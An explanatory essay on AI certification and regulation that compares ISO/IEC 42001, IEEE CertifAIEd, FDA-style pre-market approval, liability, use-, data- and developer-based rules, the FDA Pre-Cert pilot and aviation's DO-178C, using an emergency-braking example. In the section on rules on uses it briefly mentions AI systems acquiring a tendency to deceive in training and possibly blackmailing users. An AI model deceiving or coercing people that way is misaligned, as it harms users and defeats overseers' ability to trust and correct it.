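# Certifying AI systems: can safety standards be tied to stated performance goals?

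## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certification is a formal statement that something meets requirements written down beforehand. Usually an independent body makes the statement after tests or an inspection, and it is valid for a limited time. Aircraft, lifts and surgical implants all go through some form of certification. It exists for people who cannot check for themselves, such as passengers who cannot examine an aircraft's wing and rely on someone who has. Standards bodies, engineering associations and governments are now extending the practice to artificial intelligence, which is at least as hard for buyers and bystanders to check.

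A car's emergency braking system might use a camera and a trained model to detect pedestrians, and brake if the car is about to hit one. If the brochure describes the car's AI as "certified", the word could mean that an auditor reviewed the maker's paperwork, that one of the engineers passed a course, or that a laboratory drove the car at dummies on a test track, which matters most to pedestrians.

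### Declarations and certificates

A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or methods. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many worldwide standards together, including one that sets the vocabulary for the whole field, ISO/IEC (2020). It defines conformity assessment, a term the EU AI Act also uses, as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", and it can be detailed or general. Both "stops within 12 metres" and "is acceptably safe" would count. Much of the trouble with AI certificates stems from the fact that the vocabulary puts no limit on how vague a requirement may be.

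An assessment follows a set order. The assessor chooses what to examine, then tests, inspects or audits it. Someone reviews whether that work was adequate, and the assessing body decides whether the object has met the requirements. The last step is to issue a statement, whose name depends on who issues it. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. A body that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user issues a certification. A consultant who works under the maker's control counts as the maker, so the resulting statement is still a declaration. Buyers, consumer groups and regulators can also assess a product, but ISO/IEC have no special term for their statements. Certifiers can seek accreditation, in which an authoritative body vouches for their competence and impartiality.

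None of these statements is a legal guarantee by itself. Certifiers repeat their checks at intervals, which is called surveillance, and they can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the object no longer meets the requirements.

### Product, process, organisation, person

Almost anything can be assessed, including a dataset or a design, but four kinds of object matter most for AI. Product certification covers the product and how it behaves, for example an AI braking system. Process certification covers how the maker collects images, trains the model and tests it. Management-system certification covers the whole company, including its policies, how it assigns responsibility and how it audits itself. Certifiers can also examine a person. IEEE, an international association of engineers, offers a professional certification in applying its AI ethics framework. The certification typically takes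 three months and costs about €1,083.

Only product certification includes a direct claim about whether the car brakes. The argument for the other kinds is that good habits tend to produce good products, which is plausible but has to be shown. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel recommended either product certification or a mix of product and process certification for AI in *Certification of AI systems*, a November 2020 white paper from a German expert platform. They argued that well-run processes can prevent malfunctions and help settle who is liable when something goes wrong. They also thought that a manufacturer could sometimes check its own processes, though the result would then be a declaration in the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

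### Three kinds of safety rule

What a certifier can attest to depends on the kind of rule it checks against. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort safety rules by whether they apply to a firm's planning, its actions, or the effects of those actions on other people.

- A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage and prescribes a design or a step. For the braking system: every car must carry a radar as well as a camera.
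- A performance-based rule applies to the results. The car must stop before it reaches a dummy that crosses its path, and the maker may use whatever sensors it likes.
- A management-based rule applies to the planning stage. The maker must list the ways in which the system could fail, decide what to do about each, keep records and correct what goes wrong.

Performance rules are very old, perhaps the oldest of the three. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), a law-review article, traces the idea of setting goals for results back to the Code of Hammurabi. Management rules are less familiar, but food safety provides an example. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff", which is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to run their own hazard analysis. A firm goes through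 its production line stage by stage, identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and chooses a limit for each point. It then monitors those points and writes down what it will do when a reading is outside its limit. The department can inspect the plan and take samples, and a firm that ships contaminated meat has broken the rule even if its plan is good.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management standards work best where firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble monitoring the results. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI developers, which probably helps to explain their appeal in this field. One drawback of such standards is that nobody is quite sure what "good management" consists of. Another is that a certificate of compliance with a management rule describes the firm and doesn't show how often its car fails to stop.

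### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can compare the code with the specification, the full written statement of required behaviour. To build a pedestrian detector, developers instead gather a large number of road images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs largely agree with the marks. Those parameters determine how the model responds to a child in a raincoat, and no line of code specifies that response for a reviewer to check. ISO/IEC (2023) draw the same contrast between machine learning and "human-coded logic", and note that it changes how organisations justify a system as well as how they build it. They add that some systems go on learning in use, so their behaviour changes after the assessment. A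 certifier therefore has to get most of the evidence from running the model, and that evidence applies only to the version tested.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate would need six parts to give a stranger useful information about the braking system. The figures in the table are illustrative; no regulator or car maker has set them.

| Part | What it settles | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
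| Objective | What the system should do or avoid | Stop before hitting a pedestrian in the car's path; do not brake hard for an empty road |
| Measure | What the tester counts | Share of test runs without contact; false hard brakings per 100,000 km |
| Threshold | The level that separates a pass from a fail | No contact in at least 99% of runs; at most one false braking per 100,000 km |
| Context of use | The conditions that the claim covers | Town streets, up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, dry or wet road, adults and children on foot; no snow or fog |
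| Evidence | Why anyone should believe it | Track runs with moving dummies, recorded drives replayed through the model, logs from a test fleet |
| End of validity | The date or change after which the claim lapses | Three years, or earlier if the maker retrains the model or changes the camera |

The objective needs both halves because a car that braked at every shadow would satisfy the first. The objective, measure and threshold together make a performance goal, but the goal means little without the context of use, which engineers of automated vehicles call the operational design domain. A 99% success rate with adult-sized dummies at noon differs from 99% with child-sized ones at dusk, and a certificate that gave only the percentage would not show which one the maker had achieved.

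How much scrutiny a system needs also depends on context. In a press release on its white paper *Certification of AI* (2020), acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The same machine is fairly harmless as a cleaner, but less so once it sends data about the home to its manufacturer.

ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The braking certificate needs both. An assessor can verify that the car stopped in 99 of 100 track runs, because those runs have already happened. The claim that it will do as well on a street in Lyon next March is a prediction, and the assessor can at most show that the track resembled the street closely enough to make it plausible.

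The last row of the table is the one the maker is most likely to object to. If its engineers find that the detector misses people at dusk and retrain it, the improved car no longer has a certificate. Jörn Müller-Quade, one of the white paper's lead authors, complains in the acatech release that firms sometimes don't develop their IT systems further because re-certification costs too much. He wants a certificate for AI that stays valid as the technology moves on. The white paper calls for regular repeat certification of systems that keep learning. It is hard to see how to meet both demands if the certificate is based on test runs of one version. A certifier could perhaps approve certain kinds of update in advance, or rerun a fixed set of tests after each one, but either way someone has to produce evidence about the new model.

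### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. An organisation of any size that provides or uses AI can adopt it. The standard requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess the impact of its systems, set objectives, audit itself and correct what it finds. This is a management rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. ISO (2023) acknowledges this, describing the standard as a way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". ISO/IEC also make a modest claim about the benefit, saying that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" in its role with AI.

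If the car maker held this certificate, a buyer could infer that the company has a procedure for identifying risks such as missed pedestrians and that an outside auditor had looked at how the procedure works, but not how often the detector misses pedestrians. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, so a maker with a mediocre detector and careful records could in principle pass.

The rules for certifiers distinguish certifying an organisation's management system from certifying its products. ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit organisations against 42001. In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) forbid certifiers from selling the same clients advice on AI management or carrying out their internal audits. They also leave marks on AI products to separate standards, though a product certifier may reuse the management-system certificate to avoid testing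 the same thing twice. *Management System Standard Certification*, from the British certifier BSI, allows clients to put BSI's management-system mark on websites, business cards and vehicles, but the mark "shall not be used on products".

### IEEE CertifAIEd: a certificate for ethical criteria

CertifAIEd, a programme that IEEE began developing in 2018, does certify individual products. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to IEEE Standards Association's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process*, assessors and developers first agree on the scope. They then ask how the system might undermine each of 26 ethical values, such as dignity and trust, in the setting where it will operate. The resulting risk profile determines which criteria apply. The developer gathers evidence into a document titled "Case for Ethics", and a separate certifier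 reviews it. Much of the evidence is documentation, such as design documents, screenshots, minutes of meetings and organisation charts.

The first pilot, in 2021, assessed a model that Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's municipal utility group, had built to sort customers' emails into about 15 categories. The model was trained on several hundred thousand emails that staff had sorted by hand, and it sorts more than 1,000 a day. Dietmar Schabus, the company's own data scientist, describes the pilot in IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. Five IEEE experts rated the system low-risk and selected 43 of the accountability criteria. The company responded with a 150-page case that the system and its use are "ethically unproblematic", and the experts agreed. Some of the criteria were technical, such as error analysis and the handling of false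 positives, but Schabus reports no accuracy figure and mentions no accuracy that the system had to reach. This hardly matters for a mail sorter when a person reads every email anyway, but it would matter a great deal for a braking system.

The programme does require more of riskier systems. For high-impact ones, IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) requires the organisation to specify the system's purpose and domain, define "an accepted performance threshold on nominal tasks", and supply test results showing that the system attains it. An organisation that moves a system into a new context must revisit all its tests. These requirements cover most of the table above, but the applicant sets the threshold. The applicant must also support the claim that the threshold is acceptable, so an assessor can object to a weak one but has no published figure to compare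 it with. Assessors mark most of the requirements from 1 to 5, and 3 is the usual pass. The mark reflects how well the evidence satisfies the requirement, not how often the system errs, so two braking systems with quite different miss rates could both earn a 3.

IEEE states that the specification is not an IEEE standard and disclaims any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It also concedes that certification cannot cover every eventuality and may become outdated without regular revision. However, the programme's public page, IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™*, still described the scheme in stronger terms in September 2026, as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI".

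## Should the law certify AI products, or govern data, uses or companies?

ISO/IEC 42001 and CertifAIEd are both voluntary, so a car maker can sell its braking system without either. Much of the argument about AI law is over whether that should change. Some lawyers want a public agency to examine an AI product before anyone can buy it. Other people would rather regulate the data that went into it, how its owner makes money, what people do with it, or the company that built it. A country could adopt several of these rules at once, but they address different harms.

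Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, the maker of the emergency braking system collected its road images lawfully and followed a careful development process, but the detector still misses some pedestrians at dusk. In the second, a video app's model predicts which clip a viewer will watch to the end, and it meets its accuracy target. The company sells advertising, so it ranks clips by expected viewing time, and because the model works well, some teenagers end up watching extreme dieting videos until two in the morning.

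### Approval before sale

The best-known proposal for product approval is modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs and many medical devices can go on sale. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a similar federal agency for software that learns from data. Before selling certain classes of algorithm, a company would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the company had taken adequate steps against harmful misuse.

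The agency would sort algorithms by complexity, write performance and design standards, and work out how coders, distributors and users should share liability. It could order companies to disclose which errors an algorithm is most likely to make, or to let a third party certify the code or training data to protect trade secrets. Its strongest power would be to require approval before sale, but only for sufficiently complex and critical algorithms, so most would be exempt. Approval could carry conditions. For example, the agency might approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, and a company that marketed it for other roads would face penalties. This is product certification with a stated context of use, plus the power to keep uncertified products off the market.

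Tutt also drafted some sample performance standards:

- With 95% statistical confidence, a self-driving car must be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and there must be fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance. The figures come from US road statistics for 2012.
- With 95% confidence, the applicants whom a hiring algorithm favours must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. Tutt adapted this from a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines.
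- A company with a stock-trading algorithm must predict the volatility of its returns with 95% confidence and report it to investors.

The trading standard is the exception because it sets no limit on volatility. The algorithm can be as volatile as the company likes, provided that investors know. The car standard is a real performance goal, and the braking system could fail a similar goal no matter how well its maker had behaved.

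Tutt argues that lawsuits alone are not enough to govern algorithms, partly because courts know roughly what makes a driver negligent but nobody has a comparable standard for an algorithm. A self-driving car might cause a small crash to prevent a worse one, and it would be hard to say whether that was a defect. Tracing the cause of a harm is difficult too. If a hiring algorithm turns away too many women, the reason could be a programmer's mistake, a problem with the training data, discrimination in society that the data recorded, or chance. Even when the cause is clear, responsibility may be divided among the company that wrote the code, the one that sold the training data, and the one that employed the person who confirmed each decision. Tutt also expects lawsuits and damaged reputations to be too slow to correct algorithms that make rare but terrible errors or do small harms that add up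 over years.

The article also describes a braking failure from 2016, when a driver died because a Tesla on Autopilot didn't brake for a tractor-trailer turning left in front of it. Tutt collected the explanations offered at the time. The sensors may have failed to detect the trailer, or the software may have been unable to tell its white side from a bright sky. The software may have mistaken the trailer for an overpass or a road sign. Or the system may have registered the need to brake but been unable to stop the car in time. A victim's lawyer would have to choose among these explanations, whereas a tester could drive the car at trailers in bright light and would only need to count the collisions.

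Much of Tutt's remaining argument is historical. In 1937 an American firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting liquid, and sold the mixture without testing whether it was toxic. It killed over a hundred people, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by authorising the FDA to review drugs before sale. Tutt expects a similar crisis to lead to regulation of algorithms, and would like the regulation to come first.

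This history explains why legislatures create such powers, but it is weaker evidence that those powers would work for software. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, while the car may receive a new detector every few months. Tutt's case for a single agency also seems weaker than the case for approval itself. He worries that two agencies could regulate the same algorithm differently if it were used in both a car and a drone. But a certificate covers a context of use, so the car and the drone would need separate tests anyway, and the vehicle regulator presumably knows more about streets than a single agency would.

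### Certification in exchange for limited liability

A year earlier, Scherer (2016) had proposed a gentler scheme in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. An agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Certification would instead limit the liability of a system's makers and sellers. Those who sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning they pay for the harm even if they were careful, and joint and several liability, meaning a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

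That addresses some of Tutt's worries about lawsuits. Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether an algorithm was negligent. Under joint and several liability, the victim doesn't have to wait while the coder and the data seller argue over their shares of the damages. The victim still has to show that the system caused the harm, which is fairly easy when a car hits someone. It is much harder for parents to show that an app caused their teenager to stop eating, because friends, magazines and other apps may also have contributed.

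The quality of the certificate matters a great deal under this scheme, because if a certified car fails to detect a pedestrian and hits them, the pedestrian has a weaker claim than if the maker had never applied. That is reasonable if certified cars rarely fail this way. But if the agency mostly reviewed documents, the maker could obtain legal protection by submitting meeting minutes and organisation charts. Companies with little to lose also have less incentive to certify, so a start-up with few assets might skip certification and go bankrupt after its first serious accident.

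### Is safety a property of the model?

Product approval assumes that an examiner can judge whether a system is safe by inspecting it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) deny that this is generally possible for an AI model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful attachment or a link to a harmful web page. The text of the email may be ordinary, such as a request to open an attachment because a project deadline is urgent. The language model that drafts the email never receives the attachment or the web page, so a developer could make it refuse every phishing email only by making it refuse emails in general. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

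Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or setting, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

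Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. This supports certifying products, because a good product certificate specifies the context. The same pedestrian detector could go into a car, a warehouse robot or a shop camera that counts customers, and a miss rate that is acceptable in the shop could kill people on the road. Nobody can say whether the detector is safe in general, but an assessor can measure how often a particular car, with this detector and its brakes, hits a dummy at dusk. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* similarly says that an engineering component passes or fails for a given application, according to what the larger system requires. It adds that safety audits of machine-learning models have no such standard and cannot specify where the system must not be used.

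The objection still applies when the seller cannot list the contexts. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that to certify an AI agent, a regulator would have to anticipate every setting and every tool the agent might use, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in the real world, similar to how society regulates driving and medical practice. However, drivers and doctors also have to pass an exam before they can start, so the comparison seems to support both certification and continuous evaluation.

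### Rules on uses

If context is what matters, the law could leave the technology alone and regulate what people do with it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome, argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The firm points out that when someone uses a hammer to hurt a person, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write special rules for making hammers. It adds that complicated development rules burden small companies most and don't affect whether a fraudster is liable for fraud.

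In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) reach a similar position for a different reason. They built DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies the way a well-known finance professor does, and the work convinced them that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible. They therefore want legislation and self-monitoring by companies to limit uses and consequences. They may well be right about guarantees, but a certificate can openly allow for failure, for example by claiming only that a car avoids contact in at least 99% of runs.

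In this debate, "use" can mean a person's conduct, as in the hammer example, or an application. *How should AI be regulated?* describes a comparison by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that relies on the second meaning. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng would have the law regulate those applications and not the motor. But regulators check dialysis machines as products, so his comparison counts against certifying bare models and in favour of certifying products built from them. In the case of the missed pedestrian, rules on conduct would help little because the driver used the braking system exactly as the manual described. A rule on the application would help, but it would be hard to distinguish from product approval.

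Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against relying on use-based rules for the most advanced general systems. One of their objections is the cost of compliance. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and corporate users to write impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans or similar services. It exempted businesses that the federal government classes as small. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer it covered might have needed these documents to post a job advertisement on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, and that users can do little to detect them. Rules for users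 would therefore offer little protection against, for example, an AI system that might blackmail them.

In practice, regulating uses also requires somebody to list them. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the applications of a system like ChatGPT and that regulating them one at a time would be bound to fail. This is a serious problem for a chatbot but hardly one for a braking system, which has one use.

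### Rules on data and business models

Data protection law has a large practical advantage over most of these proposals because it already exists. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to collect it for specified purposes, and it limits important decisions about people made by purely automated means. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, finds that privacy, data protection and cybersecurity dominate the enforcement of AI rules worldwide. Rules on automated decisions are also developing more from privacy law than from dedicated AI statutes.

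The strongest argument for this approach is that it can act before harm occurs. A company barred from building a detailed record of a teenager's worries cannot use that record to choose videos. The law also protects people whose data went into a system that works perfectly, which a performance test would not do. But a legal right to use an image does not ensure that the detector recognises the person in it. The braking system's maker could respect everyone's privacy and still have too few pictures of people at dusk. In principle, strict data rules could even make such pictures harder to collect.

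Rules on business models start from how a company makes money. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of algorithmic pricing, in which a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. The surveillance used to collect data for this practice can invade privacy. The pricing model may be working exactly as its owner intended, so improving it would only make the practice more effective.

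Advertising on video apps raises the same problem. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, and requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. These rules limit some of the ways a company can use what it knows about a viewer, but the company can still earn more when people watch for longer. A stricter law could ban ranking by expected viewing time for children, or limit the advertising revenue a company can earn from them. Even then, a service funded by subscriptions might try to maximise viewing, because people who watch a lot are presumably less likely to cancel.

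Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, gives a reason for caution about starting with technical standards. She argues that regulation based on managing risk tends to focus on improving a technology and to neglect whether anyone should use it at all, a tendency that the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist". Certification is open to this criticism. Once an agency has published a standard for recommenders aimed at thirteen-year-olds, the debate may shift to whether a given recommender passes, and a legislator who wanted to ban them all would find it harder to be heard.

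### Rules on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI. As an illustration, they suggest a law that applies to any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI models. The law could require as little as publishing information about risky activities or as much as the constant inspection a nuclear plant undergoes. They take no position on how strict it should be. Ball has separately proposed private certification of such developers.

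They compare drugs with banks. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve the pill. A bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators watch the bank. They think frontier AI is closer to banking, since its developers keep changing their models, connecting them to other software and using them internally. The braking system is somewhere in between, because its camera and brakes are like the pill, but an update over the mobile network can change the detector in every car overnight.

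Regulating companies rather than models also avoids some awkward definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold yet beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Legislators who regulate models must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company's spending is easier to track, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to change more slowly.

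Some dangers don't involve a product. A developer may fail to guard a valuable algorithm against theft or to notice a saboteur on its staff. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how AI companies' badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models involved, so examining products before sale would have been too late to prevent the attacks. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also look beyond particular applications to regulating AI as a technology.

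Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, but courts and regulators can treat related firms as one, and with so few firms at the frontier the split would be easy to spot. They take the second objection more seriously, which is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss them. They admit that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They deliberately leave out narrow systems that perform one task, such as classifying images, so their argument is no reason to avoid certifying a pedestrian detector, although people sometimes present product rules and company rules as rivals.

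### Which rule catches which harm?

The table applies each rule to the two invented cases. The braking system's maker is blameless and the recommender meets its accuracy target.

| Rule | Braking system misses pedestrians at dusk | Recommender keeps teenagers watching harmful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Catches it if the standard sets a maximum miss rate and the tests include dusk | Misses it if the standard covers only accuracy |
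| Certification for limited liability | Encourages testing; an uncertified maker pays the victims | Weak, because victims would struggle to prove the cause |
| Data protection | Misses it, since the data was lawful | Limits profiling, but not ranking by general popularity |
| Business-model rules | Miss it | Catch it if they change what the company earns from viewing time |
| Rules on users' conduct | Miss it, since the driver did nothing wrong | Miss it, since the viewers only watched |
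| Rules on developers | May lead to better testing, but this maker was already careful | May force the company to look for the harm and report it |

Approval before sale is the only rule that deals directly with the missed pedestrian, and it does so only if someone chose the right tests. It might also work for the recommender. Tutt rightly says that algorithms that predict which films people want to watch "are not necessarily dangerous if they fail", but a standard for the video app would have to deal with what happens when the prediction succeeds. An agency could in principle require a trial in which some teenagers use the app and others don't, and set a limit on lost sleep. It would then need to decide which harms count and how much of each is acceptable, and the company would have a strong commercial reason to argue for a generous limit. Given these difficulties, changing what the company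 earns may be simpler.

### The FDA's attempt to appraise companies

The developer row of the table depends on the assumption that a good company makes good products. The FDA spent five years exploring how far it could rely on that assumption through its Software Precertification Pilot Program (Pre-Cert), which began in July 2017. Makers of medical software update their products often, and the FDA thought the 1976 device law suited such products badly. Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", ask for less information about each product, and monitor how the products performed once on sale.

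In the appraisals, FDA staff met software engineers, clinical specialists, customer-service teams and others, and looked at areas such as leadership, risk management, outsourced work and testing. They also identified 250 indicators and measures a company could track, in nine categories that included complaints, defects and rollbacks (updates a company has to undo). FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that indicators of how well the processes worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone. That finding could help designers of management-system certificates for AI, since auditors can easily spend most of their time on procedures.

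The FDA limited the pilot to nine participants because a US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it asks ten or more parties the same questions. It also restricted any formal use of the new approach to De Novo classification, a route for new types of device with no equivalent on the market, and few of the participants' devices qualified.

The FDA first used submissions it had already reviewed to test whether company information could replace part of a product review. Reviewers received a summary of the company appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. Two formats looked workable: a short statement that the company had passed, which reviewers would accept without looking further, and a full report, which they would study in depth alongside the device. High-level summaries in between were the least useful and "prompted more questions than they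 answered", particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

The FDA then ran prospective tests comparing "mock" packages of company and product information with an ordinary De Novo review. Every product still went through the normal process, so the pilot never decided whether a device could go on sale. The FDA concluded that this was not the best way to test the idea. It had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, because it didn't want to constrain the design too early. The results were too vague to inform decisions about devices.

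In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and called the approach impractical under its existing legal powers. It could not require participants to supply anything that the law did not already demand. They volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare. The De Novo route caused another problem, because when the FDA uses it to classify a new type of device, the requirements it sets, called special controls, also bind later makers of equivalent devices. Rules written for a precertified company would therefore have applied to competitors that had never joined the small pilot.

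A different statute could remove all of these obstacles, so the end of Pre-Cert is not evidence that certifying companies is a bad idea. The pilot also did not measure whether devices from highly rated companies worked better for patients. FDA staff observed that participants relied on indicators from processes that produce high-quality products, but the pilot had only nine volunteer companies and no comparison group, so it could not establish that such processes predict better devices.

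One FDA finding that did not concern legal powers also counts against relying on appraisals of companies alone. The agency found that these appraisals could not replace reviews of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk ones. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to determine which could rely on an appraisal alone. It did think appraisals could cover what a company's products have in common, so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. For the braking system, an auditor could check once how the maker labels images and handles complaints, but each new detector would still have to be tested with dummies at dusk.

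Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who mostly represents established device companies, had doubted the pilot's legal basis from early on. He told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency had wasted years on a programme it should have known it lacked the authority to run. A scheme based on a company's record also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have little to show an appraiser, and Thompson considers start-ups essential to the industry. He preferred a 2019 FDA idea in which a maker describes in advance how its algorithm may change and how it will test each change. The agency had already approved several products on that basis without any new law.

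## Why must a certificate state an objective?

Someone who tests a braking system by driving a car at dummies at dusk still has to decide what counts as a pass. That depends on what the system is for, so neither more testing nor appraising the company that built the detector helps.

### From a pass to an objective

Certifying a system means reporting that it met a criterion, such as no contact in at least 99% of runs. A criterion can exist without an objective, since an inspector could enforce a rule that every car must carry a radar without asking why. But nobody can judge whether the radar matters, or whether 99% is enough, without asking what the system should achieve.

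The choice of measure depends on the objective too. Suppose a detector finds 97% of the pedestrians in a large set of photographs. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so if the misses fall at random, the detector will usually find the same person a moment later and the car will stop. If the misses are all people in dark coats, the car may not brake for them at all. The score is 97% in both cases, and somebody has to state that the car must not hit people before we can tell that this score is the wrong measure.

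An objective that leaves some cases undecided may also leave the verdict undecided. For example, a tester might do 1,000 runs, 40 of them with a dummy riding an electric scooter. The car hits 15 dummies, 8 of them on scooters. If scooter riders count as pedestrians, the car avoided contact in 98.5% of runs and fails. If they don't, the tester drops the 40 scooter runs, leaving 7 collisions in 960 runs, and the car passes with 99.3%. More runs would not settle this, because the dispute is about what "pedestrian" means.

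This matters less when the result isn't close. A car that hit only 3 dummies in the 1,000 runs would pass on either reading, so the question about scooters would not affect the result. An objective therefore doesn't have to decide every case, only enough of them that the rest could not change the result. "Acceptably safe", which the ISO/IEC vocabulary allows as a requirement, does not meet this standard because it leaves every run open to dispute.

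### How aviation traces code to its purpose

Aviation has probably the most developed method for tying software to a stated purpose. Its main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and an earlier version from 1992. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes what it demands at level A, the strictest of five levels, which applies to software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Engineers have to produce a chain of requirements that ends in source code. For a stall warning, the chain might run like this:

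- System requirement: warn the crew before the wing stalls.
- High-level software requirement: sound the alarm when the wing's angle to the airflow exceeds the limit for the current flap setting.
- Low-level software requirement: twenty times a second, compare the sensor reading with the table entry for that flap setting.
- Source code: the lines that make the comparison.

The engineers must be able to follow the chain in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code and a test, so a forgotten function shows up as a requirement with neither. Every piece of code must also lead back to a requirement. Code that does not is considered extraneous, and the certifier records it as a finding even if it works correctly, because nobody has decided what it should do and so nobody can have tested whether it does it.

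The tests must also be thorough. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, points to a DO-178C criterion that requires testers to test the conditions behind each decision in the code. If the alarm sounds only when the angle is too large and the aircraft is airborne, the tests must show that each of those conditions can change the outcome.

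None of this guarantees that the top-level requirement is good. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. By most accounts, the code met Boeing's requirements, and the mistake was in the requirements themselves. Still, the requirements were written down, which made it much easier for investigators to find the mistake.

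### Why a learned model breaks the chain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, carried out two studies, known as CoDANN, of how to certify neural networks. The first examined a landing-guidance system and the second a system for spotting other aircraft. The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes machine learning as a paradigm in which "data and code drive the function instead of code only". The code that runs a network is short and fairly ordinary. A reviewer could trace it to requirements fairly easily, but would learn almost nothing about which aircraft the network fails to spot.

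The backward check is hard to apply to learned parameters because nobody can name the requirement behind an individual one. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the engineering bodies writing a new standard, describes a similar difficulty, in which a machine develops the low-level design and engineers cannot trace that design directly to functional needs. A certifier who applied the check strictly would have to record every parameter as a finding. Accepting "this parameter helps to detect aircraft" as a trace would make the check useless, because every parameter would pass.

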